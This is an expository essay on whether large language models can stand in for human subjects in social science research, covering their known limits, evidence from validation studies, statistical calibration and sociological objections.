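Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of data, such as records of psychology experiments. This changes the model's parameters and can undo some of the habits that developers train into a helpful assistant. Fine-tuning is much cheaper than building a new model, which few researchers could afford.

Steering, which Kozlowski later applied to words like "winter", can also make simulated subjects differ from one another. For example, a researcher could find a direction for political conservatism and shift the model's vectors along it by a different amount for each subject. Anthis and colleagues consider this exciting but advise caution in applied work, since some steering has had limited effect and harmful side effects.

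Simulating interactions builds on agent-based modelling, in which researchers give many simulated individuals simple rules and observe what the group does. In the best-known example, from 1971, Thomas Schelling used agents that did not talk to each other to show how neighbourhoods become segregated. *In Silico Sociology*, by Kozlowski and colleagues, proposes using LLMs as the agents, so that researchers could simulate a parliamentary debate or a scientific conference millions of times from different starting points. Researchers would then test the patterns they found on human subjects, though the paper suggests that simulation may be the best evidence available for some events that are hard to observe.

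### The limits Kozlowski and Evans name

In the abstract of their 2024 preprint, Kozlowski and Evans counted nine characteristics of LLMs that are likely to make simulated subjects unrealistic, and named four of them: atemporality, social acceptability bias, uniformity and poverty of sensory experience. The published article lists six: bias, uniformity, atemporality, disembodiment, linguistic cultures and alien intelligence. Disembodiment seems to be a new name for poverty of sensory experience, and social acceptability bias probably became part of bias.

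**Bias.** In a simulation, bias means getting particular groups systematically wrong. LLMs' answers lean towards the opinions of wealthy, young and liberal people in Western countries. Developers' efforts to make models fair and agreeable can add other errors. Anthis and colleagues point out that about 90% of Fortune 500 chief executives were men in 2024, so a model that assumed an equal split would simulate executives' behaviour less accurately. They advise concentrating on the biases that reduce accuracy, and conveying a person's background through context instead of labels.

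Anthis and colleagues attribute uniformity, the low variation among simulated subjects, to training, which rewards a model first for predicting the most likely text and then for producing answers that users like. Their example is a game in which each player requests between 11 and 20 points and receives that number, plus a 20-point bonus for requesting exactly one less than the opponent. People's choices vary widely, with a median of 17, but the LLMs in one study almost always chose 19 or 20.

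The suggested remedies are to vary the prompts more, steer subjects in different directions, or raise the temperature, a setting that makes unlikely words more common. Uniformity is still a problem, however. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) found that simulated samples kept only about a quarter of the real spread of opinion. Uniformity is especially damaging in simulated interactions. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2025) argue in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary* that when agents all respond alike, the group's behavior tends to be predictable. Researchers then learn less from running the simulation.

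**Atemporality.** A person answers a survey on a particular day, with that week's news in mind and some expectation of what comes next. An LLM has no fixed place in time because its training text mixes many periods. Its knowledge also stops at a cutoff date, and recent years outweigh earlier ones because they supply more of the online text, as Lin (2025) explains in *Large Language Models as Psychological Simulators*.

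This limit applies to the COVID-19 study too. The cutoff kept the pandemic out of GPT-3's training text, but that text also included much older writing, so the model didn't specifically represent Americans in October 2019. Anthis and colleagues suggest adding news articles to the prompt to bring a simulated subject up to date. Simulating people from an earlier period is harder. *ChronoCulture* (2026) reports that naming a year in the prompt does not reliably help. Some researchers now train models only on old text, an approach that *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) discusses.

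**Disembodiment.** Text-only models learn about hunger and crowded rooms only from written descriptions. Anthis and colleagues, citing Kozlowski and Evans, write that LLMs represent space differently from people because they have limited contact with the physical world. Kozlowski and Evans cite studies of smell and gesture, two parts of social life that leave little trace in writing. One possible remedy is to train models on images and video as well, which Kozlowski and colleagues had already recommended in 2024 as a way to learn the patterns of social life beyond language. But video records only how a crowded room looks and sounds, so these models would still lack the experience of being in one.

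**Linguistic cultures.** This limit seems to concern the link between a model's language and the culture it reproduces. Kozlowski and Evans cite research on political biases and inconsistencies in bilingual GPT models. If a model's politics change with the language of the prompt, a researcher who interviews simulated Chinese citizens in English may get different political views from one who interviews them in Chinese. An obvious precaution is to run the study in both languages and compare each set of answers with human answers.

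**Alien intelligence.** A model can match human answers using methods that no human uses. For example, researchers found that a small language model used trigonometry to do a kind of addition. This matters because a person who answers a question sensibly can usually handle a slight rewording of it, but an LLM may not. Hullman and colleagues cite Kozlowski and Evans among the sources for this brittleness. Much of the early evidence comes from older, weaker models, but better answers alone don't show that newer models produce them in a more human way. Anthis and colleagues therefore recommend studying models' internal workings and repeating the evaluations as new models appear.

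Kozlowski and Evans also want the methods to keep up with the technology. Their published abstract adds a warning, absent from the preprint's, that validation against data from human subjects "remains essential". But simulation is most attractive where such data are hardest to get, so a researcher must validate the model on one set of questions and trust it on another. The COVID-19 study gives a rough idea of how much accuracy can drop between the two. GPT-3 got the direction right on 95% of the familiar questions, which could have been checked beforehand, and in 84% of cases on the new ones.

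## Disputes over simulated subjects as evidence

The 2025 position paper *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* responds to doubts about simulated subjects. Anthis is the first of its eight authors and Kozlowski the fourth. Anthis and colleagues define a simulation as the use of language models to generate "accurate and verifiable" data that researchers can treat as if it came from human subjects. They reviewed 53 papers that compared LLMs with specific human datasets. They concluded that simulations are already good enough for pilot and exploratory studies, and may later be good enough for complete ones.

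Their best evidence comes from three studies. In the largest, Luke Hewitt and colleagues had GPT-4 predict the results of 70 survey experiments on representative American samples. After an adjustment for measurement error, predictions and results correlated at 0.91. That correlation accounts for about 83% of the variation, not the 91% that Anthis and colleagues state. Laypeople predicting the same results reached 0.84, and experts, where their forecasts were available, did about as well as GPT-4. Marcel Binz and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model on data from 160 psychology experiments, and it outperformed existing cognitive models. Joon Sung Park and colleagues interviewed 1,052 Americans for one to two hours each and put the transcripts into prompts. The simulated subjects predicted the participants' survey answers 85% as well as the participants' own answers from two weeks earlier did.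 If someone repeats 80% of her answers, her simulation gets about 68% right.

Anthis and colleagues sort the difficulties into five challenges: diversity, bias, sycophancy, alienness and generalization. Diversity and bias largely match the uniformity and bias that Kozlowski and Evans had named. To address diversity, Anthis and colleagues consider richer prompts, steering, and asking the model what share of people would choose each answer. In one comparison of three ways to get such shares, having the model state them in words worked best, but performance was low overall. They also ask researchers to report whether each bias found makes the simulation more or less accurate.

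Sycophancy is the tendency to please the user at the expense of accuracy. In trust games, GPT-4 is more trusting than people are, and simple instructions like "you need to trust the other player" change its behaviour but not people's. Anthis and colleagues think that fine-tuning and expert-style prompts could reduce sycophancy, but they admit that a model asked to forecast as an expert might also predict whatever the researcher seems to want.

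Alienness is what Kozlowski and Evans call alien intelligence. On personality questionnaires, LLMs reproduce the broad patterns but do poorly on individual questions, and the correlations between their traits are much stronger than in people. Generalization means staying accurate on questions, instruments and populations that scientists haven't studied yet. To address these two challenges, Anthis and colleagues propose developing better theories of what LLMs are doing and testing models repeatedly as they improve. They call all five challenges tractable, but concede that the methods they discuss for the first three may not fully solve the last two.

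### Variation among simulated people

Simulated answers that vary too little distort results even when their averages are right. Suppose a message raises support for a policy by 5 points on a 100-point scale. If people's answers have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 20 points, the standardized effect is 5/20 = 0.25. If the simulated answers have a standard deviation of 10, the same 5 points give 0.5, so the effect looks twice as large.

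Supporters' best argument is that simulated people are too alike because researchers tell the model so little about them. Park's interviews provided far more information and also reduced the largest differences in accuracy between demographic groups. But a model can be accurate without reproducing the variation among people. If 70% of people favour a policy, a model that answers yes for everyone is right 70% of the time but shows no disagreement.

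Recent tests of conversation have weakened the supporters' case. In *Social Simulations with Large Language Model Risk Utopian Illusion*, Bian, Han and colleagues (2025) used eight models to simulate chatrooms of two to eight people and compared them with records of human chats. With every model, consecutive messages were closer in meaning than in the human chats. The simulated chats were also more positive in tone, and topics from the first few turns dominated them for longer.

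The social roles the models generated were also unrepresentative of the world's workforce. Professionals made up between 26.6% and 62.2% of the roles, compared with 10.4% of the workforce. Farm workers and others in elementary jobs made up at most 6.4%, compared with 40.2%. This problem is easier to fix, because researchers can supply the roles themselves. When Bian and colleagues used personas written by people, different speakers' messages became less alike, though individual speakers often repeated themselves more.

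A harder result for Kozlowski's side comes from his own lab, and Evans is one of its authors. Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, let three copies of a model talk for 1,000 rounds without a topic or task. They did this three times with each of five models, including GPT-5.6-Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They turned each block of ten rounds into a vector eₜ and measured how far the conversation had moved from its opening block:

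distance = 1 − cos(eₜ, e₁)

Over the last 500 rounds, the distance averaged only 0.192, even though the speakers kept using new words. In a separate comparison, human discussions on Reddit scored 0.140 higher on this measure than LLM conversations of the same length on the same topics.

Kong and colleagues then tried 13 remedies, and none reliably widened the range of meaning. One was raising the temperature, which Anthis and colleagues recommend testing. As the setting rose from 0 to 2, the vocabulary of the model Phi-4 grew about 36-fold, but its distance from the opening fell from 0.15 to 0.02. Mixing different families of models didn't help, and neither did using versions with weaker safety training. Training a model to be more varied made separate runs differ, but only because each run broke down into its own repetitive and often nonsensical text.

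Unlike real conversations, these included no news or other new information. Kong and colleagues also tested most remedies with only three runs per model, so they could have missed modest improvements. None of the remedies gave the speakers interview transcripts, and the only steering was against sycophancy, whereas Kozlowski and his co-authors propose steering subjects towards different social and political positions. The results are therefore stronger evidence against long simulated debates than against surveys in which each subject answers alone.

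Guilbeault and colleagues defend simulation on other grounds, arguing that it is valuable because it measures the aggregate structure of a culture and need not copy individual minds step by step. This is a reasonable defence of the COVID-19 study, which only compared party averages. It doesn't cover studies of polarization, because how widely people disagree is itself part of that aggregate structure.

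A fair sceptic should be persuaded if simulated subjects built from interviews matched the full spread of people's answers, both within and between groups, on questions the interviews did not cover. If the simulated answers still varied too little even with two hours of material on each person, supporters would have to limit their claims to averages.

### One model and many standpoints

Nelson and Einhorn are concerned that a model could produce a realistic spread of opinions and still assign them to the wrong people. In the earlier work with word embeddings, they write, "the corpus was the perspective". An LLM trained on text from all communities and periods represents no one in particular, and researchers can't easily separate the perspectives that went into it.

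Nelson and Einhorn suspect that better models will make this worse. They cite the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. Under this hypothesis, models' internal representations become more alike as the models grow and learn from more varied data. Additional data rules out some representations, larger models are better at finding those that remain, and training favours simple ones. A model might then represent human experience as a whole very well, but any single social position less well.

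This last step doesn't necessarily follow, because what a model writes also depends on the prompt. Two models with the same internal picture of the world could each still write convincingly as different people. Supporters can point to the COVID-19 study, in which a single model gave both liberal and conservative answers and usually got the direction of the difference right.

But American partisans write a great deal about themselves, and other groups have left less text. Hullman and colleagues describe a study in which Wang and colleagues asked LLMs to answer questions as members of a demographic group, including questions about what it is like to belong to that group. The answers tended to be closer to what outsiders expected members to say than to what members said. Another study found LLMs less consistent when a persona held an unexpected view, such as a conservative who is open to immigration.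 In a large set of simulated replications, the share of main effects that LLMs reproduced fell from 77% to 42% for studies of socially sensitive topics such as race and gender.

Steering might recover a standpoint hidden inside a model. Nelson and Einhorn tried a public demonstration that strengthens a feature for cats in one of Google's Gemma models. At a strength of 192 the output was coherent and recognizably catlike, but at 300 it broke down. They point out that being a suffragist or a nineteenth-century abolitionist involves a whole system of meanings and experiences, which is much harder to isolate than "catness".

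The other solution is to return to a limited corpus. Talkie-1930 is a language model trained only on text up to 1930, and TypewriterLM's training text stops at 1913. Excluding later text removes the most obvious anachronisms, whereas an ordinary LLM playing someone in 1914 might mention a building from 1928. But when Nelson and Einhorn asked Talkie questions to identify its historical perspective, its assumptions and language seemed more typical of the late nineteenth and early twentieth centuries than of the interwar years.

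This was an informal trial, and a model's answers about its own outlook are weak evidence. The result is still plausible because a cutoff date excludes only later text, leaving older text in the training data, as with GPT-3. *The Geometry of Culture* avoided this problem by training a separate model for each decade, but that is harder with an LLM, which needs much more text than word2vec.

Törnberg and Uitermark (2026), in *Social Physics in the Age of Generative AI*, argue that LLMs have a standpoint rather than speaking from nowhere, because their training text overrepresents certain voices and languages. They add that the models' fluency makes this standpoint harder to see. Bian and colleagues found an imbalance in books, with professionals accounting for 52.2% of the mentions of occupations they counted in Google Books and farm and elementary workers for 1.7%. A corpus limited to old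 books is likely to overrepresent certain voices too.

Wang's comparison is a good way to settle the question for living groups. Supporters would have a strong case if a model's answers came closer to what members say than to what outsiders expect them to say, especially if this held for groups that have written little. To test simulations of people in the past, researchers could train a model on text from before 1950, for example, and compare its answers with opinion polls from the next few years. Polls would test the model's opinions but not its reasoning, and Nelson and Einhorn note that no benchmark exists for how people in a given period understood their world.

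### Answers that nobody has checked

Both tests compare the model with real people, so they leave open what a researcher may conclude when no such comparison exists. The blog post *llms as behavioral study participants* (2025) argues that to know a simulation is good, a researcher has to collect enough human results to validate it, which are the same results the simulation was supposed to replace.

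In February 2026, Hullman and colleagues identified two conditions for safely replacing human answers with simulated ones. First, the model must not have trained on the kind of study in question, because it could then do well on the test cases by memorizing them. Few developers of the best models publish their training data, so researchers usually have to study something that happened after the model's cutoff, as the COVID-19 study did. Second, the model's errors must not distort the quantity the researcher wants to estimate, which high accuracy doesn't guarantee.

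Suppose that Democrats and Republicans both give $50 to a charity on average, and that a model predicts $52 for Democrats and $48 for Republicans. Its average error is zero and each group's figure is only 4% off, but it has invented a $4 gap between the parties. In general, if Z marks the group (0 or 1) and ε is the model's error, then

error in the estimated gap = Cov(Z, ε) / Var(Z)

Hullman and colleagues cite a demonstration in which labels that were 90% accurate led to an estimate that was off by about 30%. The estimate's 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

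Their preferred alternative is statistical calibration, which combines a sample of real people with a larger number of simulated answers. One version estimates an average as

estimate = Ȳ − λ(f̄ₚ − f̄ₛ)

Here Ȳ is the average answer in the sample, f̄ₚ is the model's average prediction for the same people, and f̄ₛ is its average prediction for many other respondents from the same population. The weight λ controls how much the predictions count. Suppose 54% of 500 people support a policy, while the model predicts 61% for them and 59% for 10,000 others. With λ = 1, the estimate is 54 − (61 − 59) = 52%. The model overstates support, but this cancels out because it affects both predictions. The remaining 2-point difference is the model's estimate of how much more the sample favours the policy than the population does.

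Calibration protects against the model's biases, but so far it has only slightly reduced the number of human responses needed. Hullman's co-author David Broska and two colleagues added 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 real ones. The combined data were as informative as at most 11,275 real decisions, a gain of about 13%. Another team started with 100 human responses and gained up to 14%.

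For a simple average with the best choice of λ, the formula above implies an effective sample size of

n / (1 − ρ² / (1 + n/N))

where n is the number of real answers, N the number of simulated ones, and ρ the correlation between predictions and real answers. Perfect predictions would have made Broska's data worth 110,000 decisions. A gain of 13% corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.35. This is compatible with the 0.91 in Hewitt's study, because the average effect of an experiment is much easier to predict than one person's decision.

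Exploratory research doesn't need the same guarantees. Researchers can try many designs on a model and then run only the promising ones with people, which Hullman and colleagues call "simulate-then-validate". They consider this approach less risky, but LLM simulations tend to produce effects too readily. In simulations of 156 published psychology and management studies, LLMs reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, depending on the model, but also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people. A successful simulated pilot is therefore very weak evidence that an effect is real.

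Hullman and colleagues credit Kozlowski and Evans with both "simulate-then-validate" and "validate-then-simulate", and cite them on the difficulty of simulating tone and gesture. But they disagree with them about "validate-then-simulate", because a good match where human data exist can't rule out systematic bias where they don't. Such a match therefore can't support a confirmatory study, which tests a hypothesis and reports the answer as a finding.

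Hullman and colleagues are right about the logic, but calibration requires surveying people, and nobody can survey the Americans of 1890. Where Kozlowski and Evans find simulation most attractive, the realistic choice is between an uncalibrated simulation and other indirect evidence. A simulation can then supply a conjecture, and how seriously to take it depends on how accurate similar simulations have been in cases that researchers could check.

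Of the 53 papers Anthis and colleagues reviewed, only Hewitt's compared LLMs' predictions of new data with people's predictions, and it didn't report how the models did on the results that people found hard to predict. Anthis and colleagues want researchers to publicly register simulated predictions, alongside expert forecasts, before collecting human data. If LLMs regularly got right what the experts got wrong, and their errors were unrelated to the groups or treatments under study, researchers could reasonably trust them in similar studies without a new check each time. There would be little reason to use them for more than pilot studies if their successes were mostly on results that anyone could have guessed.

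### Language and social action

Even a model that predicts every survey answer might be poor evidence of what people do. Törnberg and Uitermark made a similar objection in a debate on AI and the science of society, published in the journal *Sociologica* in August 2026. Simulated people can talk, argue and persuade one another, which makes a simulation look realistic but doesn't show that the same mechanisms operate in society. Institutions, power and inherited inequality also shape how people interact, and Törnberg and Uitermark say the new simulations do not begin to address them. They add that LLMs are trained on social science, so a simulated group that behaves as a famous theory predicts may only be reproducing the theory.

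Castelle (2026), in *Is Language Social Action?*, starts from nearly the opposite premise, arguing that language *is* social action and that computational social scientists neglected this for decades. He finds Kozlowski and Evans too polite about that history. They attribute the crude agents of older simulations to the difficulty of specifying realistic ones, while he attributes them to an aversion to the idea that language makes up much of social life. He nevertheless notes that LLMs, unlike human actors, have no bodies and have parameters that don't change with each interaction. Marres (2026), in *Social Physics, or the Interpretative Turn?*, reports a related objection by Carrie Friese, who holds that interpreting social life requires attention to particular situations, bodies and feelings.

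These views are more compatible than they seem. An eviction notice performs an action through words, as Castelle's position implies, but it works because courts and police can enforce it. Researchers could program such consequences into a simulation, so that a tenant who doesn't pay rent loses the flat, and have the LLM generate the conversation. Park and colleagues did something similar in 2023 by placing LLM agents in a small game world. The outcome of such a simulation would depend partly on rules the researchers wrote, as in the older simulations.

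The best test would be to forecast behaviour in field experiments before the results exist, such as whether tenants pay rather than whether they say they would. Hullman and colleagues expect LLMs to do better on tightly specified surveys than in the field, where much of what affects behaviour is unobserved. If a model forecast both equally well, that would greatly weaken the objection that simulating what people say is not enough to predict what they do, while success on surveys and failure in the field would be direct evidence for it.
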